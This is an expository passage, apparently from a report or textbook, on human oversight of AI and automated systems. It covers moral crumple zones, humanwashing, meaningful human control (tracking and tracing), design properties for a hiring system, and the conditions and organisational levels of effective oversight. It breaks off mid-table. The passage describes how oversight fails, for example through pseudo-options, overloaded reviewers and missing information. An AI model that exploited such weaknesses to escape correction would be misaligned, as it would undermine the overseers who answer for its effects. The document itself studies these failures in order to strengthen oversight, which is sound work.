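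The regulator may not need a person to approve trades, whether it wants to delay them or contain errors. Exchanges could delay trades by collecting orders and executing them in batches at fixed intervals. Automatic tripwires can contain errors by halting trading when algorithms behave unusually, and markets adopted these after the "flash crash" of 2010. People were useful after that crash, when regulators reset the market, because they had time to think.

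Conflicts between roles are harder to notice when someone disguises one role as another. Professionals who fear for their jobs have a good reason to claim that they catch errors, and sometimes they do catch them. But better software might prevent more errors. Crootof and colleagues think that if the aim is to keep people employed, everyone should say so and debate the downsides.

### Blame without power

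After the *McCain* collision, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide. Nobody responsible for developing or installing the navigation system faced any known consequences, and the Navy committed almost half a billion dollars to putting a modified version on its destroyers.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls a person in the captain's position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Such a person takes the blame for a failure over which she had only limited control. This protects the reputation of the technology and, with it, the people who designed, bought or maintained it.

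One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency cooling pumps because they believed there was too much water in the system. They had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, and they did so wrongly because that tank stayed full. More than a third of the uranium core melted. A presidential commission recommended better design of the equipment people use, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. The *Los Angeles Times* had already blamed "human error" in a front-page headline.

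In Elish's other main case, Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors over the Atlantic in 2009 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles the computer treated the airspeed readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on this aircraft.

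Elish also criticises how American regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. It meets that standard even if a crash results from the handover, so only the pilot counts as having failed.

The people in these cases had very different amounts of control. The pilots of Flight 447 had more than four minutes, and a standard manoeuvre would have saved the plane. The driver of the Uber car in Tempe got a warning 0.2 seconds before impact. Elish's concept covers both cases and helps us notice when blame exceeds control, but it does not measure how much blame each person deserves.

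Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before investigators have done their work. Within days of the Uber crash, the local police chief said the company was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had disabled the car's own safety features. Experts expected these features would otherwise have stopped the car in time. Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Those accidents became public almost two years after the first one. By then, inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer.

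These few well-known accidents cannot show how common the pattern is. But Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, also describe a tendency to hold drivers primarily responsible, even for crashes they could not reasonably avoid. Beckers and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect drivers to stay vigilant while the car drives itself.

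Elish deals with how the public perceives blame, and Crootof and colleagues add a legal incentive. American judges regularly hold the person in the loop liable for accidents with robots, so a company can protect itself by leaving the last step to someone else, even someone who can do very little.

### Reassurance without effect

A moral crumple zone protects a system after an accident by shifting blame to a person. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for talk of a "human in the loop" who has no evident effect. Such talk protects the system before any accident by making people feel safe. A bank can use the same clerk for both purposes, mentioning her in its brochure and then blaming her when a loan goes wrong.

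Legal rules can reward this. Wilson and colleagues write that the European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that their systems involved one. Crootof and colleagues note that in the United States, software that advises doctors can avoid costly review by the Food and Drug Administration if its makers intend doctors to check the basis of each recommendation for themselves. The exemption does not depend on whether doctors actually check. Developers at Duke University worked closely with regulators to make sure that Sepsis Watch, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, qualified as this kind of software.

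The doctors may examine every warning carefully, so seeking such an exemption is not humanwashing in itself. A bank that advertises human review could show its effect by publishing how often its clerks go against the score and how those loans turn out. The rate of disagreement alone would prove little, because clerks who rarely disagree may be careless or may have good software.

### When an accountable person is worth having

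A person can be valuable even if she corrects few errors, because she can be held accountable. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. An applicant may want someone at the bank to take responsibility for refusing him, and a manager who will have to answer for the software has a reason to test it before buying it.

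This is a good reply to people who judge oversight only by its error rate, but it holds only if the person could have acted differently. Crootof and colleagues would hold a person responsible if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. A doctor with advisory software and an unhurried appointment can meet this standard, but a bank clerk with two and a quarter minutes for each file can't, even if her job description says the decision is hers.

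Formal power to overrule an algorithm isn't enough if using it is dangerous. In many American states, doctors must consult an algorithm before they prescribe opioids and other controlled drugs. The company behind the algorithm insists that its NarxCare score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But doctors who overrule a high score risk prosecution for overprescribing, and researchers worry that the software wrongly flags cancer patients as people who go from doctor to doctor for drugs. A doctor who follows the score and leaves a patient in pain has made the final decision, but under threat of prosecution.

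People should also answer only for what they control. The clerk can answer for ignoring a document in the file, the manager for the cut-off score, and the software company for a model that undervalues a whole district. Crootof and colleagues doubt that putting a human in the loop would make the police more accountable for their use of facial recognition. An officer who confirms a false match can answer for that match, but she did not decide which neighbourhoods the police would watch.

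## When control is meaningful: tracking, tracing and four design properties

A person can be present when an AI system acts, like a safety driver in a test car or a clerk who signs off a loan, without having meaningful control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give three reasons. First, she may be able to influence one part of the process but not the part that matters most morally, or may have so little information that she only presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. Second, even if her actions make a real difference, she may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances or may misjudge what the machine can do. Third, criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a government cannot make an operator responsible just by declaring that she is.

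*Meaningful human control* means human control that is good enough. A system meets this standard if its behavior responds to human moral reasons and investigators can trace that behavior to a person who understands it.

### A term from the weapons debate

Once launched, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics object that such weapons cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack is proportionate, and that it is wrong in principle for a machine to control life and death. They also worry about a *responsibility gap*, where nobody can properly be held responsible for a harm. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias presented this as a dilemma about all machines that learn, in which society must either use them and give up holding people responsible for what the machines do, or keep human responsibility and do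 without the machines. Blaming an operator who had little control, as in Elish's moral crumple zones, only hides the gap.

Article 36, a British weapons policy organisation, put the demand for meaningful human control at the centre of this debate. In *Meaningful Human Control*, a paper for the organisation, Roff and Moyes explain that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that policymakers still have to define the concept together. According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, Roff and Moyes consider five things essential: predictable and reliable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for users, the opportunity to intervene in time, and mechanisms for accountability.

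An open term made it easier for states to agree, up to a point. The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed the principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. But Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* observes that the consensus stops there, and that even supporters of the requirement disagree about its content. Some influential countries, particularly the United States, resist the term itself because, Project Ploughshares reports, they fear scrutiny of their own militaries.

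Supporters disagree, for example, about how close the person has to be to the attack. Some scholars want an operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance in time and space, but they doubt that current procedures ensure it. Among other things, a commander would have to assess the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, its resistance to tampering and the training of its operators, and she may be unable to do so even if it is her official duty.

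### Responsibility at a distance

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of everyday moral responsibility to explain what control at a distance requires. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if they have *guidance control* over it. Guidance control has two parts.

The process by which a person decides must be *moderately reasons-responsive*. In a broad enough range of circumstances, it must lead the person to recognise strong reasons for or against an action and to act on them. Someone with agoraphobia may recognise a reason but be unable to act on it, as when she sees that a stranger in the street needs help and knows that she ought to go out, but cannot.

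The process must also be the person's own. She must believe, based on evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to her because of those effects. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin chose that method and is still responsible for the result. A process instilled by brainwashing may respond well to reasons, but it isn't the person's own because the reasons are someone else's.

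Fischer and Ravizza are *compatibilists*, who think people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes. Some philosophers think responsibility needs a special human power that escapes such causes. On that view, giving a decision to a machine might automatically end human responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can avoid this conclusion by treating the machine as part of the process through which people decide and act. They adapt the two parts of guidance control into two conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*, which apply to people and machines together.

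### Tracking

The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and equipment lie between people and the final effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain responsiveness with an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that knowledge has to follow the facts even when the facts change. For some fact $P$, such as the presence of children at a military target, a system tracks $P$ if two statements are true:

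- If $P$ were false, the system would not report $P$.
- If $P$ were true, the system would report $P$.

Both statements cover situations that may never have arisen, so a good record does not prove that a system tracks the right thing. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

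The system has to track people's reasons as well as facts. Suppose the bank decides that a missed payment during a serious illness should count for less. If the scores of applicants who missed payments for that reason then go up, the software tracks the bank's reason. If scores also vary with postcodes that nobody at the bank considers relevant, the software is also tracking something other than the bank's reasons.

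How responsive a system must be depends on its use. A care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. Designers can also make the task easier instead of improving the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, two things. The first is what the system can do and how its use may affect the world. The second is that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards her because of those effects and her role.

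A person can be responsible for a harm without being at the controls when it occurs. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving properly at the moment of a crash, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system has a duty to check beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible even though he could do nothing at the critical moment. If he did his part and an engineer or inspector did not, responsibility traces back to them. Designers therefore also have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

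The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits very well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they had too little training. Together, the two groups have all the knowledge they need, but no individual meets the tracing condition, so there is a responsibility gap even though nobody meant any harm.

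Taken literally, the condition is still quite lenient. It requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain and covers only what that person understands, not whether they have the power to change the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven clearly want more, because they write that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. But a company could meet their definition as written by employing a well-informed engineer whose warnings its managers ignore.

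### Four properties, and one hiring system

In 2022 a team of engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers turned tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can act on. They applied the properties to two hypothetical systems, an automated car and a hiring system.

In the hiring case, applicants record video answers to questions the employer wrote in advance. Software scores their suitability from their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, which it correlates with traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. The designer trained the software on interviews with the employer's current staff and on their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software automatically lists the applicants who go through to the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer gets an explanation. The employer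 wants to spend less on staff to screen applicants and to hire a more diverse workforce, and believes that software is less prone to bias than people.

The team's first property is that the system has *an explicit moral operating domain* and stays within it. Carmakers already specify the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated car can drive. The team would also specify what a system ought and ought not to do, because a system may be able to do things it shouldn't, just as a hammer can be used as a weapon. Designers would identify the values at stake through case reviews, interviews and workshops, and then build in limits. Aircraft software, for instance, can block commands that would take a plane outside its safe range. The team admits that moral limits are much harder to enforce and will remain blurred, so people must decide when to depart from them and whether to use the system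 at all. In the hiring case, the employer wants less discrimination and more applicants, while applicants may want control over how they present themselves, and nobody has written down how to balance these concerns.

The next property, *compatible representations*, requires people and software to have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in control. If a driver thinks the car is steering while the software leaves the steering to her, nobody is steering. In hiring, the most important of these pictures is what counts as competence. "Teamwork" means different things on a hospital ward and in a sales office. The software's version is whatever facial expressions, words and tones accompanied good reviews among existing staff. A manager who reads the score as a measure of teamwork may have something quite different in mind.

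The team also wants *responsibility to match authority and ability*. It adopts a rule from research on shared control between drivers and cars, which we can write as

$$\text{responsibility} \le \text{authority} \le \text{ability}.$$

The rule means that people should not be responsible for more than they have the power to decide, or have the power to decide more than they can judge, though responsibility, authority and ability are not measured quantities. The hiring manager has plenty of authority because she can move the pass mark and choose whom to hire. But without an explanation she cannot tell whether a score is wrong, so her authority exceeds her ability, and giving her more authority would make the mismatch worse.

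The last property is *explicit links between the system's actions and people who are aware of their moral responsibility*. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system's design or use should know at the time that she is responsible for what follows. An investigator should also be able to readily find the human decisions behind any outcome. The team acknowledges that this property may demand more than the original tracing condition. Without such links, though, an outsider would find it hard to check whether anyone meets that condition.

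The team uses the hiring case to illustrate the properties but does not fully assess it. Judged by all four properties, the case has some strengths but fails overall.

| Property | What passes | What fails | What the designer would have to change | What the employer would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral operating domain | The employer has a stated aim, to reduce bias | Nobody has defined acceptable uses, evidence or trade-offs | Remove signals that nobody can justify for the job, and block uses outside the domain | Agree the limits with applicants and staff, and drop the system if it cannot keep to them |
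| Compatible representations | The employer chooses the questions | The score and the manager may mean different things by "competence" | Score answers against criteria for the particular job, and state the score's limits | Define those criteria, and tell applicants what they are |
| Responsibility matched to authority and ability | The manager can change the pass mark and decides whom to hire | She cannot judge a score, and applicants cannot correct one | Explain scores before selection closes, and allow corrections | Train managers, give them time, and let them admit applicants below the pass mark |
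| Links to responsible people | The pass mark leads back to the employer | A rejection does not lead back to particular choices about data and traits | Record who chose the data and traits, and why | Name who answers for the pass mark and for rejections |

Some of these changes are more urgent than the table suggests, because the employer sees only the applicants who pass. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, 100 pass, and the software wrongly rejects 40 strong applicants among the other 900. The manager could interview the 100 carefully and never discover the mistake. If she also reviewed 50 of the rejected applicants at random, she would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 40. She still wouldn't know why the software rejected them, but she would have a reason to investigate.

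The team argues that a system which completely lacks one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, and that improving any of them gives people more control. It does not claim that the four properties guarantee meaningful control, and how much is enough depends on the context. An employer could therefore claim some progress on every property by writing a two-line statement of values and keeping a log that nobody reads.

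### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a system to follow human reasons but does not specify whose. They could be the operator's, the designer's or a legislator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition may therefore disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

Herman Veluwenkamp, a philosopher at Groningen, proposes narrowing the choice by having systems track *normative reasons*, the considerations that really count for or against an action. He distinguishes these from *motivating reasons*, the considerations on which someone acts. A hiring manager may choose people because they resemble her, but the resemblance is not a good reason to hire them.

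Kozlovski (2025) replies in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that this is sometimes too strict. An automated car should refuse to drive over a neighbour's flower bed for a passenger who wants revenge. It is less clear that it should refuse to take a gambler to the casino because he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. Kozlovski thinks an explicit moral domain would help, because the designer could specify that the car should ignore a passenger's reasons for choosing a destination.

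Normative reasons create a further problem because, on some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a reason to prevent discrimination applies equally to the designer, the employer and everyone else. If so, knowing that a system tracks this reason isn't enough to determine which of them should answer for the system. One solution is to use tracking only to assess the system's behaviour and to use the tracing condition to assign responsibility.

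Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, prefer to tie the reasons to people's roles. A research supervisor has a commitment to her own students that a stranger does not have, even if everyone has some reason to want students to do well. Likewise, a hiring manager has a particular duty to treat her company's applicants fairly. Baum and colleagues accept that their answer covers only cases where someone has such a role. It works well for hiring, where the roles are clear, but it gives applicants only a person who must consider their interests, not a say in what the system tracks.

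### When reasons do not settle the choice

Even if everyone agrees on the relevant reasons, the hiring software still ranks all applicants in a single order, treating each as better than, worse than or exactly as good as every other. Kozlovski argues that reasons often don't produce such an order, a situation he calls *reasons underdetermination*. He uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, yet they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would decide the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. More data or computing power doesn't help, because the two lives differ in kind and have no common unit of comparison.

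Kozlovski examines three proposals for making tracking work and finds that none deals with the problem. Restricting a system to normative reasons fails because good reasons often leave the choice open. A moral domain excludes some reasons, but the rest may still not decide the case.

The third proposal, from Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, is a "proximity scale", which orders reasons by how closely they influence an action. The intention to turn right is closer to the action than the plan to get home safely. Under their sample rule, a car follows the closest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, a driver takes over the steering and then fails to slow down for an obstruction. The car takes back control because her wish to drive conflicts with safety.

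Kozlovski objects that designers would need to invent a common unit to give each reason a value. He imagines an officer responding to a mutiny, who must weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A program could calculate a best response, but only from made-up weights. The objection is convincing for the mutiny but less so for Lucy, because the sample rule needs only a ranking of reasons, not a numerical value for each, and most people would rank avoiding a crash above the pleasure of driving. The scale is much less useful in hiring, where one applicant's experience and another's originality are equally close to the decision.

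Kozlovski also sees a problem for tracing. In a case he takes from Kevin Baum and others, an executive called Herbert rejects an applicant, April, on the advice of accredited software. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it isn't and can't see how it reached its recommendation. Kozlovski argues that Herbert lacks three kinds of responsibility. He isn't *accountable*, in the sense of deserving blame, because he could not have known what he was doing. He isn't *answerable*, because he cannot explain the recommendation. And the discrimination isn't *attributable* to him, because it doesn't express his values.

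Even a true explanation of the software's reasons, the usual remedy, may be insufficient if those reasons do not settle the choice. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B and gives A's age as the reason. The doctor knows that other factors favour B, but not why A's age outweighed them. To answer for the decision, she needs to know what trade-off the designers built in. A simpler explanation may be enough for assigning blame alone, because it can at least show that the system did not rely on a plainly bad reason such as race.

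Kozlovski describes several possible responses without settling on one. Designers could define a vague criterion more precisely, for example by taking "best applicant" to mean "most likely to meet this year's sales target". This produces an answer, but somebody has to choose the definition. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that when options are "on a par", a person can commit to one of them and so create a new reason for choosing it. The software could also decline to recommend anything, which would limit its usefulness if such cases are common.

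The objection counts heavily against strict rankings and automatic cut-offs, but it does not defeat the tracking condition itself. A system can respond to reasons without always finding a single best option, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never require one. Instead of ranking every applicant, the hiring software could return a group it cannot sensibly rank, and the manager could choose among them and answer for her choice. She would have to hold more interviews, which the employer bought the software to avoid.

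### How vague the standard can be

The open wording of "meaningful human control" helped diplomats, but it causes problems for anyone who has to build or inspect a system. "Human" could refer to the designer, the manager, the applicant or a government. "Control" could mean control of the training data, the inputs, the results or the decision to use the system at all. "Understand" is also unclear, and Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how a system typically behaves or whether someone needs expert knowledge of its inner logic. He thinks the framework leaves this open on purpose so that it can apply to surgical robots as well as cars.

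That is a reasonable defence of a general standard. The law of negligence also relies on a vague idea, reasonable care, but courts have clarified it through many cases. Meaningful human control has no comparable body of decisions, and scholars have illustrated it largely with imaginary examples. Until that changes, a company that claims to have meaningful control should at least name the person in control, what that person controls and which reasons the system is supposed to follow. Otherwise two companies could make the same claim about entirely different arrangements.

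### Control gaps instead of responsibility gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that the debate started from the wrong problem because there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, either nobody is to blame for a harm, so no blame is missing, or the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the debate should focus on whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

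Some critics of the concept of a responsibility gap prefer to speak of *control gaps*. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) defines these as cases in which an agent's actual causal control does not match the moral control it ought to have or imitate. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes dividing it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Baum and colleagues speak of control gaps too, because they want to build acceptably safe systems rather than find someone to blame afterwards.

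*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* rejects "deflationism" (dismissing responsibility gaps), "fatalism" (treating them as unsolvable) and "solutionism" (expecting a new law or technical tool to close them). The dispute depends partly on what responsibility includes. Kozlovski lists the four gaps that Santoni de Sio distinguishes: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Only the culpability gap is mainly about blame. The others concern whether people can explain what happened, whether institutions can answer to the public, and whether anyone feels obliged to prevent harm.

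April's rejection shows why this wider list is useful. If the designer is to blame because it never tested the software for bias, then Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are right that no blame is missing. But Herbert still can't tell April why he rejected her, and he may never have thought it was his job to ask about testing. Even an excellent explanation would be little comfort to April if the company kept using the software. Under both views, designers would start in much the same way, by testing the software before anyone's application depends on it.

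### Control in the service of bad aims

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons and its conduct traces back to someone who understands what it does, but the attack is still unlawful.

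The 2022 team acknowledges the same limit in its four properties. The properties help people recognise their responsibility and act on it, but they can't stop someone from deliberately designing or using a system unethically, and they don't ensure that the system protects human rights or the environment. For example, an employer that wanted to exclude older applicants could have excellent control over a discriminatory system if it wrote that aim into the moral domain, agreed with the designer on what to measure, trained its managers and recorded every decision.

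This concession fits badly with Veluwenkamp's proposal that systems should track only good reasons. On his view, the commander's weapon fails the tracking condition because military advantage is not a good enough reason for an unlawful attack. Meaningful control would then rule out more wrongdoing, but we would also have to say that a weapon doing exactly what its commander wanted was out of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version avoids this odd result and leaves the commander with no excuse.

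## What an overseer needs, and who must supply it

A commander who knowingly fires an unlawful weapon can have meaningful control over it, but nobody would choose her to supervise it. Overseers are there to reduce risk, so they have to want a safe result as well as be able to bring it about. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from this purpose. They conclude that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

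- *Causal power*: she can make enough of a difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would achieve.
- *Self-control*: she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to the interests of users and others.

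On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, which gives a short formula:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \text{moral responsibility} + \text{fitting intentions}.$$

The commander is responsible for the attack, but she has no wish to reduce its risks, so she fails as an overseer.

### How oversight fails when one condition is missing

How much causal power an overseer needs depends on the system. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while a university admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard the software's recommendation and report the fault. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button, or an objection that everyone ignores by default, a "pseudo-option". In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their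 teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that it had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Epistemic access requires only enough knowledge to recognise the risk and find an action that reduces it. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. According to the EDPS, pilots hesitated or struggled to override it because they had too little information and training, and this contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

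An overseer can have the right button and knowledge and still lack self-control. Supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect. But Sterz and colleagues count a reflex as self-controlled, as when a supervisor slams the stop button because a robot is about to injure someone.

An overseer with bad intentions can cause harm. A racist reviewer of university applications could override the software to mark down people of colour whom it ranked highly. Conflicting duties are probably a more common problem. A hiring manager may have to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If she can correct an unfair result only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, she has a reason to leave the result unchanged.

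Sterz and colleagues accept that words like "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding out why oversight fails than for certifying that it works.

The things an overseer needs also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one. An employer who gives overseers only meaningless options may therefore weaken their sense that the result depends on them.

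### One head scan, three levels of oversight

Sterz and colleagues' conditions apply to a person in a particular situation. A doctor may meet all of them for the scan on her screen but know nothing about the thousand scans her colleagues read that month. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by twenty researchers led by Susanne Gaube, Markus Langer and Tim Miller, also covers the organisation she works in.

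It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law requires it. "Deliberate" means that somebody has assigned them this role and trained them for it, so a nurse who happens to notice a fault is not an overseer. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. This standard is harder to meet than Sterz and colleagues' conditions, because a well-informed, well-rested and conscientious clerk might still miss most errors when the errors are hard to see.

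The framework has two layers. The *task layer* contains the work, the AI system, any people who use the system and the organisation's rules for the work. The *oversight layer* contains the people who oversee the task layer, with their own tools and rules. One person can have a role in both. Overseers work in a loop, in which they monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then monitor the result.

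In the researchers' main example, a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect areas, gives a probability of bleeding and moves suspicious scans up the radiologists' list. The main dangers are a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and unnecessary treatment. The tool is less reliable if the patient moved, if harmless calcium deposits look like blood, or if the images come from a different type of scanner.

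If the hospital installs a new scanner and the tool starts to miss small bleeds in the scanner's images, three levels of oversight apply.

*Real-time oversight* deals with the individual patient. A radiologist compares the tool's result with the image, the patient's history and earlier scans. She sees a bleed that the tool did not mark, writes the correct report, alerts the neurosurgeons and records the discrepancy. Because the tool did not flag the scan as suspicious, the scan was also lower on her list, so she has protected this patient only if she reached it in time.

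*Systemic oversight* means looking for patterns across patients. In a monthly review of the records, a clinical safety officer and a senior radiologist find that most of the missed bleeds were on images from the new scanner. They can ask the company to retrain the tool, and the hospital's governance committee can suspend its use on that scanner's images in the meantime.

*Compliance oversight* concerns legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer checks whether the tool's approval covers the new scanner and whether the hospital must report the missed bleeds. A regulator can demand retraining, restrict the tool's use or withdraw its approval.

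Each level depends on information from the others. If the radiologist corrects her report but doesn't record the correction, the safety officer will find no pattern. *Keeping an Eye on AI* says that monitoring requires the relevant signs to be available and the overseer to be able to notice them and to interpret them correctly. To intervene, she must be able to act, and there must be a workable action that addresses the risk. A radiologist who suspects the new scanner but has no way to report it could meet every requirement for monitoring and still be unable to solve the problem.

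The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and diagnosis. The hiring example revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. These examples are written descriptions, so they show the template can help people find gaps, but not that it reduces harm.

### Who supplies what

An overseer can provide very few of these things herself. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), divides the work between the designer and the deployer in a non-binding guide to the EU's AI Act. The designer builds the interface, the stop mechanism and the technical means for people to intervene. The deployer decides how much the system may do alone, adapts its procedures and trains its staff. Much of this is also a legal duty.

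Data protection authorities have made more detailed recommendations about working conditions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight, and recovery time after emotionally demanding decisions. In Britain, the ICO's *Human review* guidance calls for a manageable caseload and for reviewers who are independent and can influence senior managers. The table sorts these and related recommendations by the condition they support.

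| Condition | The designer supplies | The deployer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Override and stop functions that are easy to reach and work in time | Written authority to use them, and another way to do the work if the system stops |
| Epistemic access | The reasons for each result, a measure of uncertainty, and the system's known limits | Qualified staff, training on past failures, and time to examine the case |
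| Self-control | Alerts that are clear and not too frequent | Enough staff, breaks, a limit on cases, and rotation between tasks |
| Fitting intentions | Little, apart from an interface that makes the work satisfying | Protection for people who override, and no conflicting duties or targets |
| All four, over time | Logs of what the system proposed and what the person finally did | People who analyse the logs and act on them |

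Information about uncertainty helps only if it is accurate. A confidence score is *calibrated* if results with a score of 90% are right about nine times in ten. If they are right only seven times in ten, an overseer who relies on the score will check them less carefully than she should. Sterz and colleagues also describe *conformal prediction*, in which the software returns a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The system proceeds by itself if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. The guarantee usually holds on average over all cases, so the software can still fail more often for a small group of people.

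Neither company can make up for what the other leaves out. A bank cannot train clerks to spot a weakness that the designer has not disclosed, and the designer has no way of knowing that the bank will give each clerk 400 files. Because an update can make earlier training obsolete, the EDPS advises deployers to review their oversight procedures whenever the system changes.

Training can't easily instil good intentions, though some researchers have tried. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, ran pilot sessions with a company, a group of researchers and a group of students. Participants wrote down risks in an AI scenario, then read aloud the one they considered most critical. The pilots explored whether such sessions are workable, but didn't test whether participants later caught more errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight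 of AI* (2025) focuses instead on the job, recommending a meaningful role, a stimulating task, autonomy and the chance to master the work. It concedes that designers may not be able to stop someone with ill intentions, but predicts that a satisfying job will make good intentions more likely. It also links a sense of making a meaningful contribution to causal power. This link is less convincing, because a clerk can feel valued while her overrides have no effect.

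Overseers need protection against reprisals, which is harder to provide than to promise. The EDPS observes that people may leave a result unchanged because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to be right. It recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators halt the whole system without risk to themselves if they suspect a wider fault. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports that the British regulator already wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for an override.

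Even good record-keeping can discourage overrides. The ICO wants a log of every override and the reasons for it, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after an override may decide not to override at all. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes two minutes of typing, overseers will accept the software's output in many close cases. A deployer could reduce this bias by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the overseer agreed.

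### Seventy-two seconds

Suppose the bank gives a clerk 400 loan files in an eight-hour shift. She has 72 seconds per file, or 63 if she takes an hour of breaks. The times below are assumptions, but a bank could measure its own with a stopwatch.

| Check | Time | Does it fit into 63 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the score, its confidence and the main reasons | 15 seconds | Yes |
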